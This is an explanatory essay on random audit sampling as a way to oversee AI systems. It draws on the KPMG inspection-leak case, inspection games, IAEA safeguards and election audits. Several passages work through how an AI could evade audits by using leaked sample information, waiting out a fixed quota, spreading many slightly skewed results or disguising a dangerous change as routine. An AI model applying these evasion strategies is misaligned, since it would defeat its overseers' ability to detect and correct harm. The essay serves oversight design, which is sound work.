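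At a 5% audit rate, the chance that a random draw misses all of 100 violations is 0.59%. If the provider can try 100 versions of the record, each with its own draw, the chance that at least one draw misses every violation is 45%. An AI system has no such opportunity if its overseer keeps the log and the system cannot write to it, because the overseer closes the log before drawing and reading the sample.

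### A leaked inspection list

The accounting firm KPMG obtained advance notice of its inspections three years in a row, each time at a different stage of the work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US regulator of auditing firms, selects some of each firm's audits every year and examines the working papers. It usually chooses them through confidential analysis rather than at random, so the inspections depend on secrecy. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB had found deficiencies in 23 of 50 KPMG audits.

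*In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out facts that KPMG admitted. In 2015, the firm hired a PCAOB official, who brought along the list of that year's inspections. By then KPMG had locked the papers for all but two of the audits on the list, and it appears that nobody changed any of the papers. The firm did use the list to prepare some of the partners in charge for the inspectors' questions.

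In March 2016, a PCAOB employee read out the names of 13 KPMG clients over the telephone. KPMG had issued its reports on these clients, but this time it still had part of the 45 days that the rules allowed for assembling the final files. Staff went through the papers of seven banks on the list and proposed revisions.

The inspectors then had no criticism of how KPMG had audited the banks' general allowances for loan losses, an area in which they had often faulted the firm. They praised two of the revised audits as especially good. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the auditing of loan-loss allowances at six. Because the banks were different and the inspectors may have looked harder the second time, the comparison only roughly measures how much the leak helped KPMG.

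The February 2017 list was potentially the most useful because it named audits still in progress. KPMG could have improved the work on those audits and neglected the rest. But one partner who received a warning grew suspicious, and the firm reported the matter before anyone changed the relevant papers.

KPMG agreed to pay $50 million, a sum that also covered cheating on internal exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Six people also faced criminal charges. After an appeals court ruled in 2022 that a regulator's confidential information is not "property" under the wire fraud law, courts vacated four convictions and the government dropped the other two cases, as Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports.

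The firm now locks its files within two business days of issuing a report. This leaves less time to alter papers in response to a leaked list, but it wouldn't help if the list leaked while the work was still going on. An overseer that logs each output as the AI produces it leaves no time to alter the outputs afterward. It can also prevent a leak during the work by waiting until the work is finished to draw up the list.

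### The price of a leaked bit

Some overseers will draw the sample in advance anyway, perhaps to book specialist reviewers. Others will rely on a computer's random numbers, which often come from a formula and can be predicted by anyone who knows the starting value. Either way, the selection can leak, so overseers need to know how much a leak would weaken the detection guarantee.

Suppose that each output has an independent 5% chance of an audit and that the AI wants to commit one violation. Somebody tells it, truthfully, whether the overseer will audit one particular output. With a probability of 95% the answer is no, and the AI commits its violation there in complete safety. With a probability of 5% the answer is yes, and the AI commits the violation somewhere else, where the chance of an audit is still 5%. So

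detection probability = *p* × *p* = *p*² = 0.25%

One bit of information has cut the chance of detection from 5% to 0.25%, a twentieth of what it was. At an audit rate of 2%, it would cut the chance from 2% to 0.04%, a fiftieth. An unreliable tip also lowers the chance of detection. If the tip is right three times in four, it gives a false all-clear in 1.25% of cases (a quarter of 5%), and an audit then catches the AI. In 27.5% of cases the tip warns of an audit, and the AI moves elsewhere and runs the usual 5% risk. The total chance of detection is about 2.6%, roughly half of the original 5%.

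The same tip hardly matters when an AI has many violations to commit. Suppose it has 100. If it learns that the output won't be audited, it can put one violation there, but the other 99 are as exposed as before, so its chance of escaping detection altogether is 0.95⁹⁹. If it learns that the output will be audited, it has to put all 100 elsewhere, and the chance is 0.95¹⁰⁰. The first case has a probability of 95% and the second 5%, so the average chance is 1.05 × 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.62%, up from 0.59% without the tip.

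For a single violation, the chance of escaping rises from 95% to 99.75%, which is the same factor of 1.05, or 1 + *p*. The loss looks much worse in this case because the chance of detection was small to begin with.

A bit can also carry information about many outputs at once. To find the most that a leak can do, suppose that the AI receives a message of *L* bits, which can take 2ᴸ different values, and chooses its violations accordingly. Compare it with a second AI that follows the same strategy but receives no message and makes one up by tossing *L* fair coins. With a probability of 1/2ᴸ, the invented message matches the real one, and the second AI then does exactly what the first would have done. Its overall chance of escaping is therefore at least 1/2ᴸ times that of the first. But the second AI has no leak, so the lower bound on detection applies to it and limits its chance of escaping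 to (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Hence, for the AI that does receive the message,

probability of missing all *k* violations ≤ 2ᴸ × (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For 100 violations at a 5% audit rate, a leak of five bits raises the chance of a miss from 0.59% to at most 19%. An insider who can see the draw can come close to that limit by dividing 3,200 outputs into 32 batches of 100 and using the five bits to tell the AI which batch the draw misses completely. There is a 17% chance that at least one such batch exists. If the five bits only reveal whether the overseer will audit each of five particular outputs, the chance of a miss rises to at most 0.76%.

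The formula also gives the number of violations a leaked bit can offset. At a 5% audit rate, every 13.5 violations halve the chance of a miss, and each leaked bit at most doubles it. After a five-bit leak, the guarantee for 100 violations is therefore as good as the guarantee for about 32 without a leak. At a 2% audit rate, each bit can offset 34 violations.

Cryptographers use a standard lemma of the same form. The *min-entropy* of a secret is *h* bits if the best guess is right with probability 1/2ʰ. *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2008), a paper on turning fingerprints and other imprecise data into cryptographic keys, shows that a message with at most 2ᴸ possible values lowers the min-entropy by at most *L* bits on average, so the message makes the best guess at most 2ᴸ times as likely to succeed.

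A small leak can remove the guarantee of detection even when the sample is still very hard to guess. A random draw of 200 outputs from 10,000 has a min-entropy of about 1,400 bits. After a three-bit leak it still has nearly all of them, and nobody could guess the whole sample. But the AI only needs 100 outputs that the sample misses, and the sample has a 13% chance of missing any given 100. Three leaked bits can multiply this chance by up to eight, which puts the upper bound on escape above 100%, so detection is no longer guaranteed with any probability. For example, if an insider could tell the AI which of eight batches of 100 the sample had missed, if there was one, the AI would escape about two times in three.

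Counting bits overstates the damage from an unreliable leak. A theorem in *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error* (2019) gives a more exact multiplier. Each message the AI might receive has a highest probability under any possible draw, and the multiplier is the sum of these probabilities. Its logarithm is called the *maximal leakage*. A truthful message of *L* bits has 2ᴸ values, each with a highest probability of at most 1, so the multiplier is at most 2ᴸ, as before. A yes-or-no tip that is right three times in four has a highest probability of 3/4 for each answer, so the multiplier is at most 1.5. If the tip is right only half the time, the multiplier is 1 and nothing has leaked.

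*A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (2019) gives the proof in a few lines. A message can raise the probability of an event by no more than the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any single draw, and averaging these factors over all messages gives the sum. The paper applies the result to analysts who choose a hypothesis after looking at their data. An analyst who searches the data for a chance pattern is in much the same position as an AI that searches the draw for a gap.

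To use any of these formulas, the overseer must put an upper bound on the size of the leak. That may be possible for a single tip or a status light. But if the AI can see a mark on every output that hints at whether a reviewer will read it, the leak could amount to thousands of bits, and the formulas then give no guarantee.

### A quota that runs out

If the AI sees each audit as it happens, fixing the number of audits is enough to leak information about later ones. In the earlier example of 100 tasks and five audits, the first task has a 5% chance of being audited. If the overseer has used four audits by the halfway point, only one is left for the remaining 50 tasks, so the next task has a 2% chance. If the overseer has used only one, the chance is 8%. After the fifth audit, it is zero.

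This need not help the inspectee. In Ferguson and Melolidakis's game, the smuggler knows the quota and sees every inspection. If he must act on exactly one day, the inspector still catches him with a probability equal to the number of inspections divided by the number of days. To see why, imagine the 100 tasks as a shuffled, face-down deck in which the five audited tasks are marked cards. The smuggler turns over cards one by one and must at some point bet that the next card is unmarked. Given the cards he has seen so far, the next card and the bottom card are equally likely to be marked. So however he times his bet, his overall chance of being caught is the same as if he had bet on the bottom card, which is 5%.

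The same result holds for several violations. An AI's chance of committing ten violations in the 100 tasks without any of them being audited is at most 58%, whether or not it can see the audits. An AI that violates in the first ten tasks has this chance. So does an AI that waits for the fifth audit and then violates ten times if at least ten tasks are left. In the other 42% of cases, an audit catches the first AI, while the second has too few tasks left and never violates. Seeing the audits therefore lets an AI avoid the risk of being caught, but doesn't make it more likely to succeed.

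For that reason, the outcome of the smuggling game depends on whether the smuggler is free to give up. Suppose there are two days and one inspection, and the smuggler loses 1 if he is caught and 1/2 if he gives up. If he cannot watch the inspector, and the inspector chooses the day by tossing a coin, he loses 1/2 on average whatever he does. If he can watch, he waits through the first day. He then smuggles safely on the second day if the inspector has already come, and gives up otherwise, so his average loss is only 1/4. The inspector's best reply is to come on the first day one time in three, which raises the smuggler's average loss to 1/3.

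The best way to spread out a quota of inspections depends heavily on such payoffs, which an overseer of an AI does not know. With ten days, one inspection and a penalty ten times the gain from a violation, von Stengel's inspector should come with a probability of 5% on each of the first nine days and 55% on the last. In another game by Ferguson and Melolidakis, a man has 20 truckloads of toxic waste and can dump one a day in a river. If disposing of a load legally costs him half as much as getting caught, an inspector with a single inspection should use it on the first day with a probability of 50%, even though that would leave the river unwatched for the other 19 days.

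von Stengel also considers an inspector who announces the odds in advance and sticks to them. The inspectee then never violates until the quota is used up. This suits the inspector in that game, who would rather have good behaviour than a caught violation, but it means that no inspection ever detects anything.

If the overseer has a new quota every week and there are 100 tasks a week, an AI that always waits for the fifth audit before violating commits more than 800 violations a year, and no audit ever catches it. Deciding after each task, independently and with 5% probability, whether to audit it would take the same number of audits on average and limit the AI to 19 expected violations before the first one audited. At the end of his paper, von Stengel similarly suggests that an inspection treaty could prescribe an overall frequency of inspections, with a public randomization device, instead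 of a fixed number.

### Draws that move together

Two ways of drawing the audit sample can give each output the same chance of inspection but lose different amounts to a leak. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with two guards and four targets. When target 1 or 2 is attacked, the defender gains 1 if it is guarded and loses 2 if it isn't. When target 3 or 4 is attacked, the defender gains 2 if it is guarded and loses 1 if it isn't. If nothing leaks, the defender's best strategy is to guard targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each. Every target is then equally attractive to the attacker, and the defender's average payoff is 0.

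Now suppose the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard. The result depends on how the defender pairs the guards:

| Placement of the guards | Chance of a guard at targets 1, 2, 3, 4 | Defender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 together (2/3), or 3 and 4 together (1/3) | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −4/3 |
| 1 and 2 (10/27), 3 and 4 (1/27), or one of the four mixed pairs (4/27 each) | 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −8/9 |
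| 1 always, with 2 (5/9), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | 1, 5/9, 2/9, 2/9 | −1/3 |

With the first placement, an attacker who looks at target 1 can work out where both guards are. If target 1 has a guard, targets 3 and 4 have none, so the attacker strikes one of them and the defender loses 1. If target 1 has no guard, the attacker strikes it and the defender loses 2. The second placement gives each target the same coverage but mixes the pairs, so an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 still has to guess where the other guard is, and the defender loses only 1/3 on average in that case.

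The third placement is the best possible against this leak. It changes the coverage so that target 1 always has a guard, and the attacker learns nothing by looking. However, the defender's average payoff is −1/3 even when nothing leaks, compared with 0 for the other two placements. Xu and colleagues prove that finding the best placement is computationally hard in general. It becomes manageable if only a few known targets can leak.

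An overseer faces the same problem when audits come in blocks. The overseer might pick one hour in twenty at random and read everything the AI produced in it, because a reviewer who reads a whole hour understands the context better. Each output then has a 5% chance of being audited. But an AI that finds out whether one output is in the sample also knows whether the rest of that hour is. Even without a leak, 100 violations in the same hour have a 95% chance of all escaping audit, compared with 0.59% if the overseer selects each output independently, also with a 5% chance. The overseer could treat the whole hour as a single output, but then the 100 violations count as only one.

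If the overseer flips a separate coin for each output to decide whether to audit it, an AI that learns the result for one output learns nothing about the others. If the overseer instead draws a fixed number of outputs from a large batch, the AI learns very little. For example, if the overseer draws 200 outputs out of 10,000 and the AI learns that a particular one is not in the sample, the chance that any other given output is in the sample rises from 2% to 2.0002%.

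## When there are few violations to find

When an overseer audits a random 2% of an AI system's outputs, a single violation has a 98% chance of going undetected, and no other way of choosing the same number of outputs guarantees a better chance of catching it. If the system commits one violation a week, the chance that an audit has caught it after a year is 65%. But some harm takes only one output, such as a leaked password or a deleted archive, and the lower bound on detection has to cover an AI that commits only as many violations as it needs to. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on how many violations it takes to do serious damage, which the overseer can sometimes influence.

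### How many audits a guarantee takes

An overseer can use the lower bound to work out how many outputs to audit. Suppose the overseer accepts a chance β of missing all *k* violations. Setting (1 − *m*/*N*)ᵏ equal to β and solving for *m*, the number of audits, gives

*m* ≈ *N*(1 − β^(1/*k*))

For 10,000 outputs and reviewers who recognize every violation they draw, the formula gives these numbers of audits:

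| Violations (*k*) | 50% detection | 90% detection | 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 670 | 2,057 | 2,589 |
| 100 | 69 | 228 | 295 |

If there is only one violation, a 95% guarantee requires reading 95% of the outputs, so sampling saves almost no work. Reading 3% is enough when there are a hundred. The formula slightly overestimates the number of audits needed, giving 2,589 and 295 in the last column where the exact calculation gives 2,588 and 294. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses the same formula. Two of its statisticians, Krieger and Burr, found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* that the formula never overestimates the sample size by more than three in any case that matters to the inspectors.

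AI systems can produce more every year without their overseers hiring more reviewers. Suppose a team can audit 200 outputs a week, however many there are:

| Outputs per week | Chance of catching a single violation | Chance of catching at least one of 100 | Violations needed for a 95% chance (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 10,000 | 2% | 87% | 148 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 18% | 1,490 |
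| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 2% | 14,900 |

The numbers in the last column are always about 1.5% of the outputs. If 1.5% of an AI's outputs are violations, two hundred audits will probably find at least one, whether the AI produces ten thousand outputs or a million. Ateniese and colleagues stress this advantage for stored files, where the number of checks needed to detect that a server has lost 1% of a file hardly depends on the file's size. But harm usually depends on the number of violations rather than their share of the outputs. A hundred fraudulent payments cost as much among a million honest ones as among a thousand. To keep the same guarantee against a hundred violations, the overseer must increase the number of audits in proportion to the number of outputs.

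### The amount that matters

Nuclear inspectors have the same problem. A government could remove uranium or plutonium from a few of the thousands of containers at a plant and falsify the records, and the inspectors cannot measure every container. They get a useful guarantee by deciding in advance how much missing material matters. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.

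This amount sets a minimum number of falsified containers. The statistical volume of the *IAEA Safeguards Technical Manual* (IAEA (1982)), which Rudolf Avenhaus helped to prepare, argues that a diverter wants to falsify as few containers as possible and will therefore empty each one completely. If the goal is *M* kilograms and each container holds *x*, the diverter must empty at least *M*/*x* containers, and the inspectors use that number as *k*. In one of the manual's examples, a plant has 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of low-enriched uranium, and the goal amount is 1,500 kg. A diverter must empty at least 75 containers, and the inspectors need 470 samples for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

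The inspectors are no better than anyone else at finding one empty container. With 470 samples they would have a 3.9% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would take 11,400 samples. They have decided to accept a loss of 20 kg. They may also accept a detection probability below 95%. The glossary lists 20%, 50% and 90% as common planning levels, which in this example would take 36, 111 and 363 samples.

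The manual shows that taking some material from each of several groups of containers, to stay below the threshold everywhere, doesn't help a diverter if the inspectors plan each group's sample as though the whole goal amount would go missing there. A diverter who takes a share *s* of the goal from one group escapes detection in that group with probability βˢ. The shares add up to 1, so the probabilities for all the groups multiply to β. In the manual's example, the diverter takes 600 kg from each of two large groups and 300 kg from each of three others. The chance of escaping is 30% in each large group and 74% or more in each of the others, but the chance of escaping in all five is only 4.4%. The manual also treats the choice of samples as a game between inspector and diverter, which gives almost the same plan, with 479 samples from the first group instead of 470.

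The count of violations also has to refer to some period. The IAEA distinguishes an *abrupt* diversion of nuclear material, in which a significant quantity disappears in a single action, from a *protracted* one, in which small amounts add up to a significant quantity over an accounting period. An overseer who counts an AI's violations week by week could overlook damage that builds up over a year.

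All of this assumes that the containers hold equal amounts. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examines what happens when they don't. The number of containers a diverter must empty then varies, and so does the chance of detection. In an extreme case, if 20 of the 12,000 containers held 75 kg each, a diverter could take the whole 1,500 kg from those 20, and the 470 samples would have only a 55% chance of including at least one of them.

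This is a serious difficulty for AI systems, because their outputs differ far more than uranium containers do. Most of a coding agent's actions could at worst waste a few minutes of somebody's time, but one in ten thousand might be able to wipe a customer's database. To use *M*/*x*, an overseer must set *x* to the most harm that any one output could do, not the average, unless they sample the most dangerous outputs separately and more heavily. The overseer must also quantify harm, which is much harder than measuring an amount of plutonium.

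### A little from each

A diverter can take all of the material in a container or only part of it. Inspectors call a container with all or most of its material missing a *gross defect*, one with some fraction missing a *partial defect*, and one with only a very small fraction missing a *bias defect*. A diverter who creates partial defects must tamper with more containers to get the same total amount, so inspectors are more likely to draw one, but each defect is harder to notice.

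Whether the diverter gains depends on which effect is larger. Suppose it takes *k* empty containers to reach the goal and the diverter instead removes a fraction *f* from each of *k*/*f* containers. Let *d*(*f*) be the chance that the inspectors' instrument notices such a shortfall. The average number of falsified containers that the inspectors both draw and notice is then

*p* × *k* × *d*(*f*) / *f*

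Spreading the theft over more containers helps the diverter only if *d*(*f*) falls faster than *f*. In the plant with 12,000 containers, a diverter who takes half the contents of each falsified container, rather than all of it, must falsify 150 containers instead of 75. If the instrument detects a half-empty container half the time, the chance of escaping stays at about 5%. If it always detects one, the chance falls to 0.25%, and if it detects one only one time in five, the chance rises to 31%.

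Quick tests tend to miss shortfalls below some threshold. According to the IAEA manual, an inspector may tip a container to feel whether it weighs roughly what it should, which might reveal that more than half the contents are missing. Another quick test might miss any shortfall under 20%. A diverter who knows this can take just under 20% from each of 375 containers and pass every quick test. The manual's solution is to measure some containers precisely as well. Because the diverter has to falsify 375 containers to stay under the threshold, 96 precise measurements are enough for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. Inspectors can therefore use the slow, expensive method on those 96 containers and the quick one on the other 470.

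Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, extend this to a series of increasingly sensitive instruments, each used on fewer items than the one before. An instrument is little use against shortfalls smaller than its typical error, so each level is meant to catch shortfalls too small for the previous level to detect. The series ends when there is no better instrument. Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, studied plants that make reactor fuel and concluded that inspectors with enough staff could catch gross defects at any stage. However, once the uranium pellets were inside the fuel rods, inspectors probably could not detect partial defects by measurement and would need another method, such as surveillance.

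The function *d*(*f*) has to come from experiment. For *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021), researchers removed plates from fuel elements, measured a handheld detector's response, and used the response curves in a simulation of inspections. They also dropped the usual assumption that a diverter takes the same amount from every item, and found that this made the effectiveness of partial-defect measurements considerably more complicated.

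An AI that helps with research could do something similar by skewing fifty results slightly instead of inventing one. Reviewers would have fifty chances to draw a skewed result, but they might mistake each one for ordinary noise. The nuclear remedy carries over fairly well. Reviewers would read many reports quickly and, for a few of them, have someone who knows the field rerun the full experiment. How well this works depends on whether they can use a full rerun to tell a skewed result from an honest one.

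### Making small losses harmless

Physics determines the significant quantity of plutonium, so inspectors can't change it, but computer scientists who study data storage can choose the equivalent threshold for their checks. *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) and *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) independently proposed random checks of files stored on untrusted servers. These checks easily detect a large loss. But changing a single bit can ruin an encrypted file, and a server that has lost one block of a 100,000-block file will pass 460 random checks more than 99% of the time.

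The solution is to combine the checks with an *error-correcting code*, which adds redundant data from which the client can reconstruct missing parts. Juels and Kaliski give the example of a file that also contains hidden check blocks, which the server cannot tell from the rest. If the server corrupts three random bits, the client probably won't notice, but the code repairs them. If the server corrupts 20% of the file, the code can no longer repair it, but each check block the client requests has a one-in-five chance of revealing the damage, so requesting a few hundred makes detection almost certain. The code and check blocks together can enlarge the file by as little as about 15%.

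How the redundancy is added matters, because the server may choose what to corrupt. In the later journal version of their paper, Ateniese and colleagues divide a file into groups of, for example, 100 blocks and add eight redundant blocks to each. The client can then repair up to eight lost blocks in a group. A server that knew which blocks formed a group could destroy data by deleting nine of them, and 460 random checks on a file of 1,000 such groups would detect this less than 4% of the time. The client therefore encrypts and shuffles the blocks before uploading them, so that the server cannot tell which ones belong together.

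After the shuffle, the server can only delete blocks at random and hope that nine fall into the same group. To succeed, it must both destroy data and pass the checks:

probability of a successful attack = probability of damage × (1 − probability of detection)

If the server deletes 1% of the blocks, it has about a 0.16% chance of doing irreparable damage and about a 1% chance of passing 460 checks, so it does both about once in 65,000 attempts. Deleting more blocks makes irreparable damage more likely but also makes detection more likely. The server's best option is to delete about 1.6%, which still succeeds less than once in 20,000 attempts. The error-correcting code only raises the number of deletions needed to do harm; the number of checks is the same as before, and a single deletion is just as hard to detect.

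Cloud storage auditors still work this way. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) borrows random sampling from these protocols. It distinguishes a check that the server still stores a file from the stronger guarantee that the owner could recover it.

No error-correcting code can repair an arbitrary bad decision by an AI. But an overseer can keep earlier versions of everything an agent changes, or act on a result only after separate runs have reproduced it. The shuffle is harder to imitate, because copies of one model may make the same mistake, and an agent that knows which runs will check each other could falsify just those.

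### Low-stakes work

*Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) describes the general condition, calling a situation *low-stakes* if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average over a long period matters. The period must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Among other things, this requires that AI systems be unable to quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources away from people.

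He was thinking about training, not audits. If the stakes are low, developers don't need to foresee every tricky situation, because they can keep retraining the system on the decisions it faces, and it will adapt before anything irreversible happens. In his formal version, the damage an AI can do before retraining takes effect is at most the largest loss from any one decision times the number of decisions made in the meantime. The aim is for the total shortfall, compared with a well-behaved AI, to grow no faster than that product times the square root of the total number of decisions. The shortfall then only doubles when the number of decisions quadruples, so the average loss per decision keeps shrinking.

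The same reasoning limits the expected harm under random audits. If each output independently has a 5% chance of being audited, the expected number of violations up to and including the first one audited is at most 20. Suppose reviewers take a day to read the outputs selected for audit, and the AI produces 200 outputs in that time. The AI would then commit at most 220 violations on average before anyone stops it, so the expected harm is at most 220 times the worst harm that one output can do. Doubling the audit rate would lower the limit of 220 violations by 10, and halving the delay would lower it by 100.

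In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) try to design a job for an advanced AI that meets the low-stakes condition. The AI does research for the company that built it, in a data centre with no outside connection. It gets a question, works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take a person one to two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. The plan relies on AI debate to judge every action, not just a sample, and on continual retraining to keep the share of bad actions low. Some bad actions will still get through, and the authors assume that each does as much harm as it could. They argue that sabotaging the research would take at least some number of bad actions, *Z*, and that the AI is very unlikely to take that many in one run.

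An overseer who audits at random could use *Z* in the same way as the 75 containers. If sabotage took 50 bad actions, and reviewers recognized every one they drew, a 5% audit rate would have a 92% chance of catching at least one. But experts estimate *Z* by imagining how an attack might go, and the AI may find a way that needs fewer actions. If five were enough, the chance would be 23%. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that *Z* could fall as continued training makes the system more capable.

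They also worry that sabotage could build up across runs, if the AI interferes with the reset or if separate runs follow a common plan without communicating. That would undermine their argument, which limits the number of bad actions in each run. Random audits are less affected, as long as they cover every run, because 50 violations spread over ten runs are subject to the same 50 coin tosses as 50 violations in one. But detection may come later, after the company has already built on some of the papers.

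Partial defects remain a problem even when stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world so full of safeguards that any big change must happen in small steps over thousands of days. He writes that things could still go badly wrong there "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people fail to understand. A large *k* helps an overseer only if reviewers can recognize the pieces.

Some work cannot be low-stakes. An agent with the access to do so can transfer a company's funds or publish its secrets in a single output, and Buhl and colleagues expect that the low-stakes condition will probably fail for the most dangerous superhuman systems. Here *k* is 1, the guarantee is *p*, and the audit takes place after the transfer or leak. An overseer who can identify these actions in advance has to check every one before it takes effect, or not give the AI the power to take them.

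## Sampling by stakes or suspicion

A uniform lottery gives a coding agent's spelling correction the same chance of review as its change to a payment system. No other lottery has a better guarantee of catching a single violation that could be anywhere, but that guarantee doesn't account for how much harm the violation could do. An overseer with 200 audits a week may prefer to use more of them on outputs that could do more harm or that look suspicious. If the overseer knows how much harm each output could do, a lottery weighted by harm still gives a guarantee against every strategy. A lottery weighted by suspicion can catch many more violations, but it doesn't provide any guarantee on its own.

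### Weighting by possible harm

Let *h* be the most harm an output could do, in dollars or any other unit. The overseer audits each output independently with probability *c* × *h*, or with certainty if that product is 1 or more. The overseer sets the constant *c*, which is the same for all outputs, to fit the number of audits available. As before, suppose that reviewers recognize every violation in the outputs they audit.

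Now take any set of violations that could do harm *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, adding up to *H*. If *c* × *h* is at least 1 for one of them, the overseer is sure to draw it. Otherwise they escape with probabilities 1 − *ch*₁, 1 − *ch*₂ and so on. For any number *x*, 1 − *x* is at most exp(−*x*), which means e (about 2.718) to the power −*x*. Hence

probability of missing them all = (1 − *ch*₁)(1 − *ch*₂)… ≤ exp(−*ch*₁) × exp(−*ch*₂) × … = exp(−*cH*)

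Only the total appears in the bound, so it is the same however the AI divides the harm among its outputs.

Suppose an AI's 10,000 outputs in a week could do $200,000 of harm in all, and the overseer can afford 200 audits on average. Then *c* is 1/1,000, and every dollar of possible harm adds a tenth of a percentage point to an output's chance of an audit:

| Most harm one output could do | Outputs | Chance of an audit | Average number of audits |
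|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 9,000 | 1% | 90 |
| $50 | 900 | 5% | 45 |
| $650 | 100 | 65% | 65 |

An AI could do $3,250 of damage in several ways. For all of them, the harm-weighted draw has at least a 96.1% chance of including a violation:

| Violations | Detection, uniform draw | Detection, harm-weighted draw |
|---|---|---|
| 5 that do $650 each | 9.6% | 99.5% |
| 65 that do $50 each | 73.1% | 96.4% |
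| 325 that do $10 each | 99.9% | 96.2% |

Under the uniform draw, the AI could choose the five big violations and get away with them nine times in ten. The harm-weighted draw removes that option but halves the chance of catching a single $10 violation, from 2% to 1%.

The harm-weighted draw still slightly favours an AI that spreads its harm thinly. *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, gives a rule that removes this advantage. It audits each item with probability 1 − exp(−*ch*), so one $650 violation escapes exactly as often as 65 violations of $10 each. The rule has the same lower bound and needs fewer audits, about 181 in this example instead of 200.

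An overseer who worries only about a single violation might weight the draw differently. In Xu and colleagues' model, guards face a single attack, and a linear program minimizes the worst expected loss by shifting coverage toward targets where an attack would do more damage. If an audited payment can still be reversed, so that only undetected violations cost anything, the same method would audit 93% of the $650 outputs, 12% of the $50 outputs and none of the $10 outputs. The expected loss from any single violation would be at most $44, but an AI could commit 325 violations of $10 each with no risk of detection. Proportional weighting protects against this kind of accumulated harm.

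### Sampling dollars

Financial auditors have long sampled this way. *Learning Sampling in Financial Statement Audits using Vector Quantised Autoencoder Neural Networks* (2020) defines *monetary-unit sampling* as sampling individual dollars in the books instead of entries. If an auditor draws 200 dollars at random and examines the invoices they belong to, a $650 invoice is about 65 times as likely to come up as a $10 one. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes the general method as sampling in proportion to an error bound, and notes that in financial auditing the bound is an account's reported value.

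That bound suits an audit of a company that may be exaggerating what its customers owe it, because an invoice recorded at $650 can't be overstated by more than $650. It is unsuitable if the company may be hiding its own debts. The auditor is no more likely to draw a million-dollar debt recorded as $10 than a real $10 debt, and can't draw a debt that the company left out of its records.

Aslam and colleagues apply the idea to elections, where officials recount some precincts' paper ballots by hand and compare the results with the electronic totals. Their example uses 640 precincts in an Ohio congressional district, which recorded between 132 and 1,637 votes each in 2004. They assume that the winner led by 1% and that a fraudster would switch at most 20% of the votes in any precinct. If all the precincts were the same size, the fraudster would have to corrupt 16 of them to change the result,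 and a uniform sample of 93 would catch this with a probability of 92%. But because the precincts vary in size, corrupting the seven largest is enough, and a uniform sample of 93 has only a 67% chance of including at least one of them.

A uniform sample needs 193 precincts, or about 95,000 recounted ballots, to get back to 92%. Aslam and colleagues weight the draw by precinct size and reach 92% with about 93 precincts and 51,000 ballots. The largest precinct then has a 41% chance of a recount and the smallest a 4% chance.

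### Where the harm figures come from

The overseer needs an upper limit on the harm from each output, which is easier to find than the exact amount. A limit that is too high wastes some audits, but one that is too low undermines the guarantee. If five of the outputs marked $10 in the example could really do $650 of harm each, the harm-weighted draw would have only a 4.9% chance of catching an AI that used them, about half the chance with the uniform draw.

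The Ohio calculation depends on such a limit, since the 20% figure is a guess about how much fraud someone would risk in one precinct before it looked odd. *Checking election outcome accuracy Post-election audit sampling* (2009) finds that limits based on this guess are usually lower than the error that could occur, so the samples are too small. If a fraudster were willing to switch 40% of the votes in a precinct, they could change the outcome using precincts with half as many voters, and the 92% guarantee would drop to 72%. Stark (2008), in *Conservative statistical post-election audits*, treats limits of this kind as ad hoc and lists firmer ones that don't depend on what a fraudster would risk, such as the number of registered voters or the number of ballots issued to the precinct.

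The firmest limits on the harm an AI agent can do probably come from its permissions. If the payment system rejects any transfer above $50, a transfer can lose at most $50, whatever the agent writes in the description. An overseer can also limit how many records an agent may change in one step. But if a monitor estimates the possible harm by reading the output, an AI that makes a dangerous change look routine lowers its chance of an audit. Some outputs, such as a chatbot's advice, have no obvious limit, because no permission setting restricts what a person might do with them.

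The guarantee depends on the total harm the outputs could do, as well as on the limit for each output. Suppose that one week the AI produces another 1,000 outputs that could each do $650 of harm, either because there is more work or because it has a reason to create them. If the overseer can still do only 200 audits, *c* falls to 1/4,250, and the guarantee against $3,250 of damage falls from 96% to 53%. To maintain the 96% guarantee, the overseer has to keep *c* fixed and do more audits.

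### Following suspicion

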